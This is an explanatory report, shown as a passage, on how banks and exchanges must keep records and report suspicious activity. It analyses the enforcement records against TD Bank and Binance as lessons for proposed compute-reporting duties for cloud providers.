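# Enforcement against firms that failed to keep records and report: TD Bank, Binance, Danske Bank and what their record says about cloud providers

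## How states rely on private firms to keep records and report

Many governments require banks and some other private firms to keep records on their customers and report some of their customers' activity. In the United States, these firms include banks, casinos, insurers, stockbrokers, dealers in precious metals and businesses that transmit money or exchange currencies. The main aim is to catch money laundering, the passing of criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts until they look lawful. Since the September 2001 attacks, another aim has been to catch terrorist financing. Some policy researchers now propose a similar duty for cloud providers, which rent out computing hardware over a network. These providers would keep compute records, which show who used how much hardware, when and where, so that a government could see who is building powerful AI systems.

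Financial firms have had to keep records and file reports for more than fifty years, and some very large ones have failed to do so. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not monitor most of its transactions. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, filed no reports of suspicious activity in six years, and Danske Bank of Denmark took in suspicious money through its Estonian branch.

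### Why a state asks firms to watch their customers

The United States requires banks to keep records and report transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the law to hearings at which Congress learned that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get around US law, and that missing records made insider trading and organized crime easier. Congress made banks keep records of accounts and transactions that investigators could obtain, and report any cash transaction above $10,000 without waiting for a request. The banking industry challenged the law in court for using banks as an arm of the state, and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it on privacy grounds. The Supreme Court upheld it in a series of split decisions. In 1990 the Treasury set up the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN),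 which receives the reports and fines firms that fail to file them.

Relying on banks is practical for states because banks already collect much of the data for their own purposes. A bank records a deposit when the customer makes it, and it needs the customer's name and balance to run the account. To get the same information itself, a government would have to put its own staff or software inside every bank. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* finds the same logic in other industries, where making firms police third parties gives regulators short of resources a useful tool. It adds that a badly designed scheme gives those firms unaccountable power.

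Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, supplied the theory. A gatekeeper, in his sense, is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, and gatekeeper liability is the penalty for failing to refuse. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought that a state should compel gatekeeping:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
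2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted harm to innocent third parties as a drawback, since a firm that must police its customers will have worse relations with the honest ones.

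Money laundering clearly meets the first two conditions. Launderers hide who they are, and a bank earns the same fee on dirty money as on clean. The third is much harder to satisfy, because a customer whom one bank turns away can try another or leave banking altogether. Judge and Kashyap describe how launderers had more reason to use money services businesses (such as check cashers, currency dealers and money transmitters) as Congress made banks examine transactions more closely, until Congress tightened the rules for those businesses too in 1994. Whether detection comes at reasonable cost depends on how much a firm will spend, and several of the large failures began with decisions about that spending.

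A bank's duty is also lighter than full gatekeeping. Zittrain recounts Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who refuse to deal with bad customers, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to steer its conduct. Laundering rules make a bank mostly a whistleblower, since it must report its suspicion but in many cases may still process the payment. Two legal scholars, Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, proposed a similar reporting duty for securities fraud. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, supports their proposal and sees its appeal. When the law punishes only knowing or careless help, a firm gains by not looking, and a duty triggered by mere suspicion makes that riskier. But he thinks gatekeeper regimes in general are hard to justify, because their defenders must show that they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than penalties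 on the wrongdoers alone, and that depends on many conditions that are hard to establish.

Reporting firms still have a conflict of interest because they depend on fees from the people they must report. Tuch lists this as a well-known weakness. The conflict is worst where a few customers bring in most of the money, as at Binance, where VIP customers accounted for at least two-thirds of trading revenue in 2019, according to internal reports. American law reduces the conflict by forbidding firms to tell customers about reports and protecting firms from being sued for making them, so the filing itself rarely loses the firm a customer. But the firm must still pay for the staff and software that find suspicious payments, and it loses revenue if it later closes a profitable account.

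### Four duties that can fail separately

US law imposes at least four separate compliance duties on banks, and a bank can perform one well while neglecting another.

A firm must first run a know-your-customer check, which means collecting and verifying a customer's identity and finding out what business the customer does. Congress added customer identification to the Act in 2001, and FinCEN later required financial firms to identify the people who own certain companies. If this check fails, every later record may be accurate and still carry the name of a shell company. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN permanently excused US companies from reporting their owners directly to the government, which leaves investigators more dependent on what banks collect. On November 17, FinCEN proposed rewriting the banks' own due diligence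 rules, according to the FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator.

The firm must then keep the record. BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, gives the general period for certain Bank Secrecy Act records as five years. For funds transfers, the record-keeping duty starts at $3,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the two agencies dropped a plan in November 2026 to lower that threshold to $250 for some cross-border payments. Keeping records matters even at a firm that reports nothing, because the firm can later do a lookback, in which it reviews old transactions and files the reports it should have filed earlier. In 2024 TD Bank reported about 98% of the suspicious transactions in a fraud that had begun more than six years before, which it could do because the data had survived.

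Firms must also file threshold reports whenever a transaction passes a fixed limit, which requires no judgment. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), its settlement with TD Bank, restates the rule for cash. A bank must report each deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 in currency within 15 days, and must add up smaller transactions that together exceed the limit. It must also verify and record the name and address of the person making the transaction. Judge and Kashyap point out that the $10,000 figure has never changed, so inflation has made far more transactions reportable than Congress had in mind in 1970. The Treasury can set lower limits in particular areas. An order that runs to March 2027 requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules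 for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher national limits for both cash and suspicion reports, with allowance for how long a bank has known the customer.

A fixed reporting threshold gives customers a reason to split a large deposit into small ones, a practice Congress banned in the 1980s. But the firm's duty is mechanical, so software can do most of it, and an outsider with the list of transactions can count the missing reports.

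The current rule on suspicious activity reports for banks is eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online code of regulations. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or someone is trying to hide its source, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets the threshold for those businesses at $2,000. Both kinds of firm have 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. A bank with no suspect gets up to 30 more days to identify one. If laundering is under way, the firm must also telephone law enforcement at once. It must keep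 a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years from filing.

Large firms find such transactions with transaction monitoring software, which screens payments and raises alerts, and with staff who decide which alerts deserve a report. A missing report of this kind is much harder to see from outside than a missing cash report, since someone has to reconstruct what the firm should have suspected. The 30-day deadline also leaves a gap, because it runs from detection and a firm that does not look for suspicious transactions will not detect them. The law addresses part of this gap with the words "has reason to suspect" and the rest with a broader duty to have a working program.

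### What a compliance program must contain

In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for anti-money-laundering programs, and in 2001 it made the programs compulsory. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule that would overhaul them, gives the history. The original elements, which people in the field call the four pillars, are:

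- internal policies, procedures and controls
- a compliance officer
- continuing training for staff
- independent testing of the program

FinCEN has added a fifth requirement for banks, customer due diligence. A bank must understand the purpose of each customer relationship, use that to build a risk profile, and keep monitoring the customer against it. Money services businesses have only the original four requirements. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), the settlement with Binance, says that these businesses must have a written program within 90 days of opening and register with FinCEN within 180 days. The same rules apply to a foreign money services business that does a substantial part of its business in the United States.

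A firm can have all of this on paper and still not comply. In the TD Bank order, FinCEN says that naming a compliance officer satisfies the rule only if the board also gives that person authority, independence, and enough staff and money. In an enforcement case, it is therefore more useful to ask about a firm's budgets and backlogs than about whether it had a policy.

### Who checks the firm, and what it risks

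The firm pays everyone who carries out the first checks. Compliance staff review the alerts, and auditors or other independent testers, who may be employees or an outside company, test whether the program works.

How closely government examiners look at a firm depends on what type of firm it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regularly examines national banks such as TD Bank, acting partly on FinCEN's behalf and partly on its own legal authority. FinCEN has delegated the supervision of money services businesses, such as check cashers, to the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency. Judge and Kashyap cite reports that this supervision is "far from effective" outside tax matters and that enforcement comes late. They attribute banks' higher spending on compliance, and what looks like a better record, to stronger oversight, but grant that banks make serious mistakes too.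 That comparison is about the best available evidence that outside examination matters, though banks differ from check cashers in many other ways.

Examiners may soon have less say over firms' compliance programs. In a fact sheet on its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN (2026) wrote that examiners and auditors should not substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's own reasonably designed program. The proposal would also require banking regulators to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice of significant supervisory actions, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026). In July, the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures. Both were still proposals in late October.

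If the checks reveal a serious failure, FinCEN can impose a civil money penalty. As part of a settlement, it can also require repairs, a lookback and an independent monitor, an outside person who verifies that the firm makes the repairs. The Justice Department can prosecute and seek forfeiture, and bank regulators and some states have their own powers. Penalties vary widely. In August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer, after the firm repeated failures for which it had earlier been fined $14.5 million.

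### What a settlement document proves

Much of what the public knows about such failures comes from consent orders and plea agreements. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that sets out findings, a penalty and the changes the firm must make, often without the firm fully admitting the findings. A plea agreement is a settlement with prosecutors in which the firm pleads guilty to named crimes and admits a statement of facts. The two carry different weight but are easy to confuse when quoted.

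FinCEN fined both TD Bank and Binance for willful violations. In civil cases under the Act, "willful" covers more than the deliberate lawbreaking that the word suggests to most readers. A footnote in both orders explains that the government need only show reckless disregard or willful blindness, and does not have to prove that the firm knew its conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. Both firms admitted willfulness in this civil sense only. A sentence such as "TD Bank willfully failed to maintain a program" could therefore describe deliberate lawbreaking or managers who had ample warning and did not act on it, and readers need the details of the case to tell which.

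The admissions are narrow too. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements of October 10, 2024, but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. Binance did the same with its plea of November 21, 2023. That plea covers conduct up to October 2022, while FinCEN's findings run to the end of July 2023, so the account of the last nine months relies on FinCEN's findings alone.

FinCEN's orders are still fairly reliable for dates, counts and quotations from the firms' files. Its investigators worked from internal memos, presentations and messages, which the orders often quote, and a listed firm with expensive lawyers has every reason to fight a false number before it signs. FinCEN's characterizations are less reliable. Its description of TD Bank's "pennywise, pound-foolish approach", for example, is an argument that was never tested at trial.

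Omissions are the harder problem, since both sides negotiate the text and either may prefer to leave something out. Investigators also depend on the firm to hand over its files. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator penalized the Swedish bank Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from an inquiry, separately from any laundering failure. The agencies are also describing a period when they were responsible for oversight. FinCEN dates TD Bank's failures from at least 2012 to May 2024, when the OCC was regularly examining the bank. As a Treasury bureau, FinCEN has little incentive to dwell on why those examinations did not end the failures sooner.

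## TD Bank: most transactions left out of monitoring

In September 2013, FinCEN and the OCC fined TD Bank a combined $37.5 million over a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer, had moved the scheme's money through the bank between April 2008 and October 2009. The bank's monitoring software had raised numerous alerts, according to *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice charges to which the bank pleaded guilty eleven years after the fine. The bank still failed to report about $900 million in suspicious activity on time. FinCEN blamed this partly on poor training, and its director at the time objected to a "poorly resourced and trained staff" doing such important work.

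In October 2024 the bank settled with four agencies for about $3.09 billion, largely because it had again failed to report suspicious activity. In the Rothstein case, staff had mishandled the alerts that the monitoring software raised, but by 2024 most of the bank's transactions never went through the software. The bank also missed another Ponzi scheme, processing more than $300 million for a supposed real estate company from 2018 to 2023. It filed its first reports only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and FinCEN found that those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. Nearly half of the transactions involved checks, which the bank did not properly monitor.

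### How most transactions bypassed the software

Transaction monitoring software applies a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule might raise an alert when a business deposits an unusual amount of cash, and another when money enters an account and leaves within days. The software can apply these rules only to transactions that the bank feeds into it with codes showing each transaction's type.

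TD Bank installed its monitoring system in 2008 with the vendor's off-the-shelf rules and did not consider whether they suited its products. Within a few years it knew the coverage had gaps, and some of its later decisions widened them. In 2011 managers "paused" a rule on large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least a decade. In 2012 employees proposed a rule for domestic automated clearing house (ACH) transfers, which carry payroll, benefits and bill payments between US banks, but a senior manager rejected the proposal. In 2013 the bank switched off two rules for funnel accounts, which take in cash in one region and pay it out in another. Staff knew these rules had led to useful reports, and the bank meant to restore them once it had fixed some data problems. Nobody was willing to do the work, and one of the rules stayed off for seven or eight years.

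Two software projects then held up changes to the remaining rules. In late 2016 the bank began upgrading to a newer version of its system and paused all rule changes until the upgrade was done. It expected to finish by October 2017 but took until December 2019. The project was short of staff and money, and at one point the bank refused a request for more computer memory because of the cost. By then it was already considering changing vendors. It chose a new system in early 2021 but began installing it only in August 2024, and it limited changes to the old one in the meantime. Between 2017 and 2021 employees proposed six new rules, including ones for cash withdrawals, high-risk countries and the payment service Zelle, but the bank put none of them into use in those years.

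Prosecutors say TD Bank's freeze on new monitoring rules lasted from 2014 to 2022. It may have begun slightly later, since FinCEN says the bank added a dozen rules between 2013 and 2015. A short freeze during an upgrade would have been reasonable, because staff would otherwise have had to build each rule twice.

TD Bank's monitoring system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers, according to FinCEN. Roughly half of funds transfers also went unmonitored, as did nearly all monetary instruments, a category that includes checks. Prosecutors calculated that automated monitoring did not cover 92% of the bank's total transaction volume from January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024. The unmonitored transactions totaled about $18.3 trillion, or roughly $8 billion a day.

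The $18.3 trillion is the value of all the transactions the bank did not screen, most of which were presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report accurately and on time, less than 0.01 percent of that total. The comparison is loose, because the $1.5 billion covers a longer period, includes cash deposits that staff did notice, and counts only what investigators found. In 2024 nobody knew how much more suspicious activity the unscreened payments contained, and this was the main reason for ordering a lookback.

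Even where TD Bank monitored a product, its rules could be nearly useless. The bank launched Zelle in April 2017 and had handled about 300 million Zelle payments, worth over $75 billion, by 2023. From 2020 it monitored them with rules written for wire transfers. One of these raised an alert when a personal account received at least $10,000 within five business days. Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. In February 2023 the bank added a rule designed for Zelle.

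### The flat cost paradigm

Under a rule that executives called the "flat cost paradigm", every budget at the bank, including the one for anti-money-laundering work, was supposed to stay level from year to year. Spending on that work was roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank's assets grew. The two people most responsible for the program, the global head of anti-money-laundering and the US compliance officer, sometimes listed following this rule as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

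The bank made some exceptions, approving overtime in 2017, bringing in contractors in 2018 and hiring more staff in 2020. But by 2022 headcount was back below its 2020 level, while the number of alerts kept rising. FinCEN also wrote that the bank knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", but gave no dollar figures in the order, so the comparison is hard to assess.

A flat budget affects monitoring because somebody has to read every alert. A new rule that works produces more alerts, so a manager who cannot hire has a reason not to want it. In 2018 TD Bank's internal auditors found that the monitoring rules did not cover every country the bank rated as high-risk. Senior managers, including the US compliance officer, then approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. Staff could remove a country that had become safer but could not add one that had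 become more dangerous. A later review of the rules for cash machines found that using the full list of countries would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%.

The same thing happened with terrorist financing. In August 2020 the bank dropped a plan to apply some of its existing rules to Zelle because a test showed they would raise too many alerts. Staff proposed a separate rule instead, and the analysis took more than a year. Managers then said new rules were "regrettable spend" unless a regulator or an exposed risk required them. The money looked wasted because they planned to replace the system, but the replacement was almost three years away.

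### Backlogs of alerts and accounts to close

Even though it monitored so few transactions, the bank could not keep up with the alerts. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen full-time employees, then recommended waiting before hiring any. By 2018 the unit had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts and about 3,000 overdue investigations and subpoena responses. It handled fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

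The bank cleared the backlog in 2020 after hiring more staff, using overtime and changing its process. During the years of backlogs, it filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports late, covering over $500 million. A late report can still help an investigation, but by then the money has usually been moved elsewhere.

Clearing the alerts created a second backlog. As investigators finished their cases, they asked the bank to close more accounts, but until about the summer of 2019 a single employee reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts. The bank placed no restrictions on customers while these requests were pending. From 2018 to 2021 the accounts awaiting closure received more than $5 billion, an average of over $250,000 each, which suggests there were roughly 20,000 of them. One belonged to an Ecuadorean brokerage registered at a home in Miami, which had moved over $200 million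 in suspicious foreign payments. Investigators asked the bank to close the account in October 2018, but the brokerage kept trading without restriction until July 2019. The bank had already identified these customers as unacceptable and had reported some of them to the government, but it lacked the staff to act on its decisions.

The know-your-customer checks had a similar problem. In September 2019 a committee of senior executives learned that the bank had never given 1.6 million customers a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against fixing the problem separately, partly because the work would compete with other projects. It also discussed how to "align on messaging to regulators".

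### Da Ying Sze and the threshold reports

Threshold reports should be harder to get wrong, since they depend only on whether a cash transaction exceeds $10,000. TD Bank filed more than 4,000 of them weeks late, mostly because of software problems, but its failures in filling out the forms were more damaging.

Da Ying Sze ran a network that laundered about $653 million in drug money and other cash, more than $470 million of it through TD Bank. He or his associates carried cash into roughly 100 branches in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and elsewhere, sometimes over $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts belonging to shell companies and other people. They then moved it out by wire or official bank check. Until April 2021 the bank would exchange cash for an official check without first depositing it in the customer's account, so the transaction did not appear on the account statement.

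Each threshold report had to name the person handing over the cash. Branch staff knew Sze, who gave them gift cards, but they left him off more than 500 reports covering over $400 million. At least once, an employee accepted a photograph of somebody else's identification on Sze's phone. Some staff later said they thought they didn't need to name him when the account holder was also present, which suggests poor training as well as bribery. FinCEN wrote that the reports directed investigators to the wrong people.

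An outsider who compared the bank's cash transactions with its reports would have found that most of these reports had been filed, even though they gave the wrong name. Investigators could still show that the reports were false because the bank had kept other records. One surveillance image shows Sze at the counter during a transaction. The report for that transaction covers over $3 million in deposits at 29 locations and does not mention him.

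Branch employees sent internal referrals about Sze's associates, including one in May 2020 that described two of them working together at different branches. A manager in the investigations unit told the branch to stop sending referrals on the same people for six months because an investigation was already open, and some employees concluded that the bank had approved the activity. An analyst also highlighted, in a monthly report, a supposed clothing company in the network that was handling $8 million to $20 million in cash a quarter during the pandemic. The US compliance officer's only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead.

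The bank filed suspicious activity reports, many of them late, on more than 70% of the network's transactions. It named Sze as a subject in only six reports, which covered less than 10% of his activity. The bank left the reports uncorrected for almost two years after law enforcement told it directly that he was making the transactions.

The bank filed nearly 2,000 threshold reports, covering over $85 million in cash, on a customer that described itself as a travel agency, but it filed no suspicious activity reports. The threshold reports required no judgment, and they gave the government a record it could search. Nobody at the bank drew the obvious conclusion that the cash was suspicious, while sales staff tracked how much the bank earned from the customer each month.

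### Bribed employees

Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager at a New York branch, processed about 1,680 official checks worth more than $92 million for Sze's network. He never named Sze on the related threshold reports, although a colleague had warned him that the activity "looks like money laundering". He took a little over $11,000 in gift cards. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July 2026, according to *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. In the same week, Edward Low, another former employee, received 24 months in an unrelated fraud case for selling confidential customer information to people who used it to empty accounts.

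Other employees helped a network that moved drug money to Colombia. They opened accounts for shell companies and issued dozens of debit cards, which the launderers used to withdraw cash from ATMs in Colombia. One of them, Leonardo Ayala, issued over 150 cards in Florida between June and November 2023 and unblocked cards that the bank had restricted as suspicious. The U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes* puts the withdrawals at about $5.5 million and his bribes at just over $6,000. He was sentenced to two years in prison in June 2026. Another former employee of a Florida branch pleaded guilty in October 2026 to helping launder $4.8 million over nearly two years (Law360, *Ex-TD Bank Worker Admits Role In $4.8M Laundering Scheme*; Appel, 2026, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*).

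The bribes were tiny compared with the sums that moved. This suggests that false entries are cheap to buy, which is worrying for any scheme that relies on junior staff to enter accurate data. Better monitoring might have caught these employees sooner. One of them opened more than 2,000 accounts, many for shell companies, and the bank's reports on five of the worst did not mention that employee. Prosecutors say the bank did not recognize its employees' part in the Colombian scheme until the police arrested one of them in October 2023. FinCEN does record some cases in which the bank detected staff misconduct and told law enforcement first.

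### Who knew and what examiners missed

The US compliance officer knew by 2017 that the bank did not usually monitor checks. A 2017 internal assessment recorded "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic transfers. The officer had delegated the approval of such assessments to subordinates. Later assessments listed ACH transfers as covered because their writers did not separate the far more numerous domestic transfers from the few international ones, some of which the bank monitored. FinCEN found that the bank had never tested which types of transaction reached the software.

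TD Bank learned the size of the gap almost by accident in the summer of 2023, when staff and an outside consultant compared what the old monitoring system and its planned replacement would cover. Over a test period of five and a half months, the new system would monitor roughly $1 trillion more in wires. A senior manager wrote that August, "WOW, there is a significant difference". The global head heard about the increase and did not tell the boards or the regulators. Over the next six months, staff gave executives at least four presentations on the difference, but according to FinCEN the executives did not put temporary controls in place or tell a regulator. The bank began repairs only when one of its regulators became aware of the gap.

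What the directors knew is less clear. FinCEN repeatedly writes that it found no evidence that anyone had told the boards about particular gaps, and that the compliance officer gave them overly optimistic forecasts. The U.S. Department of Justice, however, says that people on the audit committee of the US holding company knew of "long-term, pervasive, and systemic deficiencies". The two accounts can both be true. The holding company's board had heard for years that the program was understaffed and the software upgrade was late, which should have prompted questions even if nobody had told the directors that most transactions were going unscreened.

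In 2013 the OCC told the bank to develop procedures for adding new monitoring rules, but the bank had no comprehensive framework for this until September 2021. Prosecutors write that the OCC, FinCEN, internal auditors and consultants all raised concerns about transaction monitoring over at least eleven years. Examiners therefore knew that monitoring was a problem, but they seem to have missed until very late that it left out the largest categories of payment.

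What the bank told regulators was partly to blame. It repeatedly cited its wire-transfer rules to at least one regulator as evidence that it monitored Zelle, without describing the thresholds that made those rules unsuitable. When a regulator found the ACH gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these transfers as low-risk, but it later could find no documents to support this. In 2017 it had rated a group of products that included them as high-risk. When the bank's own auditors reviewed its risk assessments, they checked whether controls existed but not whether anyone used them properly.

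An examiner could have found the gap by comparing the total value of each type of payment in the bank's accounts with the total that entered the monitoring software, without judging whether any individual payment was suspicious. FinCEN does not explain why no examiner made that comparison in more than a decade, or whether one tried.

Police and prosecutors had more success in getting the bank to report individual customers. The bank filed no suspicious activity reports on a group of supposed precious metals companies until April 2022, more than a year after they began depositing large amounts of cash. By then it had received several subpoenas. Another group of customers told the bank that their wires would not exceed $25,000, then moved over $1 billion through it, mostly between July 2023 and April 2024. The bank reported them only after several inquiries from law enforcement, while it was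 itself under investigation.

### How four agencies reached $3.09 billion

The agencies announced penalties totaling about $3.76 billion, but the bank owed less because some of the money counted toward more than one settlement. FinCEN credited $543 million that the bank was paying to the Justice Department and the OCC. The Justice Department credited $123.5 million of its forfeiture toward the Federal Reserve's penalty, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

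| Agency | Penalty announced | Contribution to the total after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1,886.9 million | $1,886.9 million |
| FinCEN | $1,300 million | $757 million |
| OCC | $450 million | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | None |
| Total | $3,760.4 million | $3,093.9 million |

The Justice Department's share was a criminal fine of $1,434.5 million and a forfeiture of $452.4 million. The department based the fine on a Bank Secrecy Act provision allowing up to $500,000 for each day on which a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering program, and it counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* says the department had never before sought this maximum daily fine against a financial institution.

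That is 3,591 days, which at $500,000 a day comes to $1,795.5 million. The actual fine was about $361 million lower because the plea agreement gave the bank a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and for the repairs it had begun. A 20% reduction gives $1,436.4 million, within $2 million of the actual fine. The "$1.8 billion" in the headlines is the reduced fine plus the forfeiture, and it is close to the undiscounted fine only by coincidence.

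The bank did not get full credit for cooperation because it was slow to tell prosecutors about ongoing problems. *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, mentions the bank's failure to identify the ACH gap and its refusal to keep certain accounts open at the government's request. Investigators sometimes want a launderer's account to stay open so that they can watch it, which is difficult for a bank that is also being faulted for closing accounts too slowly.

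In the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2025), the bank admitted to a single conspiracy with three aims: to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, to fail to file accurate threshold reports and to launder money. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The laundering part probably rests on the employees who helped move cash to Colombia, since a company can be criminally liable for what its staff do at work. Prosecutors alleged that executives knew of serious weaknesses and would not pay to fix them, but not that they set out to launder money.

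### The asset cap, the monitors and the repairs

The OCC also capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion. The cap limits how much they can grow by taking deposits and making loans, however profitable the new business might be. Unlike a fine, it costs TD more the longer the bank takes to repair its compliance program. It is therefore probably a better penalty for a bank that had spent a decade postponing compliance work to save money, though the size of the cost depends on how much the bank would otherwise have grown.

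The Justice Department required an independent monitor for three years, and FinCEN required one for four. An outside consultant, working under FinCEN's monitor, must carry out the lookback. FinCEN also ordered two kinds of review that it had never imposed before. One covers which employees were involved in the failures or kept quiet about them, and the other covers what caused the gaps in the bank's data. A data review in 2012 would presumably have caught the missing ACH transfers.

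TD Bank began fixing its compliance program before the settlement. It replaced its US compliance officer in May 2023 and nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. In April 2024, one of its newer rules, which flags changes in a customer's behavior, led the bank to report suspicious transactions that had started four years earlier. But the bank still had not fixed its monitoring of domestic ACH transfers and checks when it signed the FinCEN order in October 2024, and it planned to phase in the new software through 2025.

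TD had still not finished repairing its US anti-money-laundering controls in December 2026. It spent US$561 million on the repairs that year and expected to spend US$350 million to US$400 million in the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Its chief executive, Raymond Chun, said that the bank was increasingly checking whether the repairs worked and would last, and that he was confident management would finish its part of the work in 2027. Leo Salom, who runs the US business, called the program much stronger than a year earlier. Both were speaking to investors on an earnings call, and managers' optimistic forecasts were part of the original problem, so the monitors' findings will be better evidence. The bank plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve.

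## Binance: no suspicious activity reports in six years

Binance, an exchange where customers trade bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, opened on July 14, 2017. As a money services business with many American customers, it had to report suspicious transactions from its first day, write an anti-money-laundering program by October 12, 2017, and register with FinCEN by January 10, 2018. Binance wrote its program about nine months late and never registered. By the end of July 2023, the last date FinCEN's findings cover, it had filed no suspicious activity reports. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported.

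Binance mostly tried to stay outside the law's reach, whereas TD Bank accepted that the law applied to it but underfunded compliance. Binance's first chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior managers' policy was never to report suspicious transactions. FinCEN quotes no written instruction from those managers, but Binance was so large that it could hardly have filed no suspicious activity reports for six years by accident. In 2021 it handled more than $9.5 trillion in trades, roughly half of all spot trading (buying and selling for immediate delivery) on centralized exchanges.

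Binance's duty to report depended on its business in the United States, which it repeatedly played down. FinCEN found that the main platform had over 1 million US customers and that Binance employed more than 100 people in the country, including senior executives. Binance estimated that trading firms and other US business customers traded over $35 billion on the platform in one month of late 2021.

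### Accounts opened with an email address

From its launch until August 2021, Binance let people open an account and trade one cryptocurrency for another after giving only an email address. These customers could withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, which was at times worth more than $130,000. Binance described its system as risk-based because customers had to prove who they were to get higher limits. It did not deal with accounts already opened without identity checks until May 2022. By its own calculations, it had four times as many US users without identity documents as with them.

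The two-bitcoin limit encouraged people to split up transfers, just as the $10,000 limit on cash reports encourages them to split up deposits. Thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Zaif in September 2018 moved more than $9.5 million through Binance in hundreds of pieces, each just under the limit. BestMixer, a service that disguised where bitcoin had come from, sent over $40 million through Binance in a similar way. A bank can connect split deposits through the customer's name, but Binance had no names for these accounts. It also gave its staff no training or tools to spot one person using several of them. A senior manager did recognize the pattern in the Zaif case, calling it "a type of standard money laundering," but advised against spending more effort on the accounts.

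Binance also could not check customers against sanctions lists without their names, as a contractor told it in March 2019. The missing names also make a lookback harder than at TD Bank, which still had its data. A reviewer at Binance can find the date and size of an old withdrawal, but may have only an email address to identify who made it. Some customers gave Binance their documents when it finally required them, but launderers presumably left.

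Binance also could not identify the clients of its brokers. It let brokers open an unlimited number of subaccounts for their clients, and until the end of 2021 it did not ask the brokers to confirm that they checked who those clients were. Some brokers were in effect separate exchanges operating inside Binance. One of them, the Russian exchange Suex, handled ransomware payments through its Binance accounts for years before the Treasury sanctioned it in 2021. Another, Garantex, carried out more than $100 million in potentially suspicious transactions over almost three years.

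Binance only began to examine the brokers' controls in 2022, and it then removed many of the brokers. About 100 remained that November. FinCEN examined roughly half and found that 6 were US firms, 16 showed clear signs of serving US customers and 22 appeared to place no restrictions on those customers. Even a complete identity check on Binance's direct customers would have missed the people trading through these brokers.

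### What Binance told a state regulator

Binance began to restrict US customers in the summer of 2019, two years after it opened. That August it had to describe its controls to a state regulator that oversaw one of its partner companies. It wrote that it detected users' internet addresses and "blocks those it determines are based in the U.S." In fact, someone connecting from a US address could continue by ticking a statement that they were not a US person. Binance accepted these statements until January 2021, even when it held information that contradicted them.

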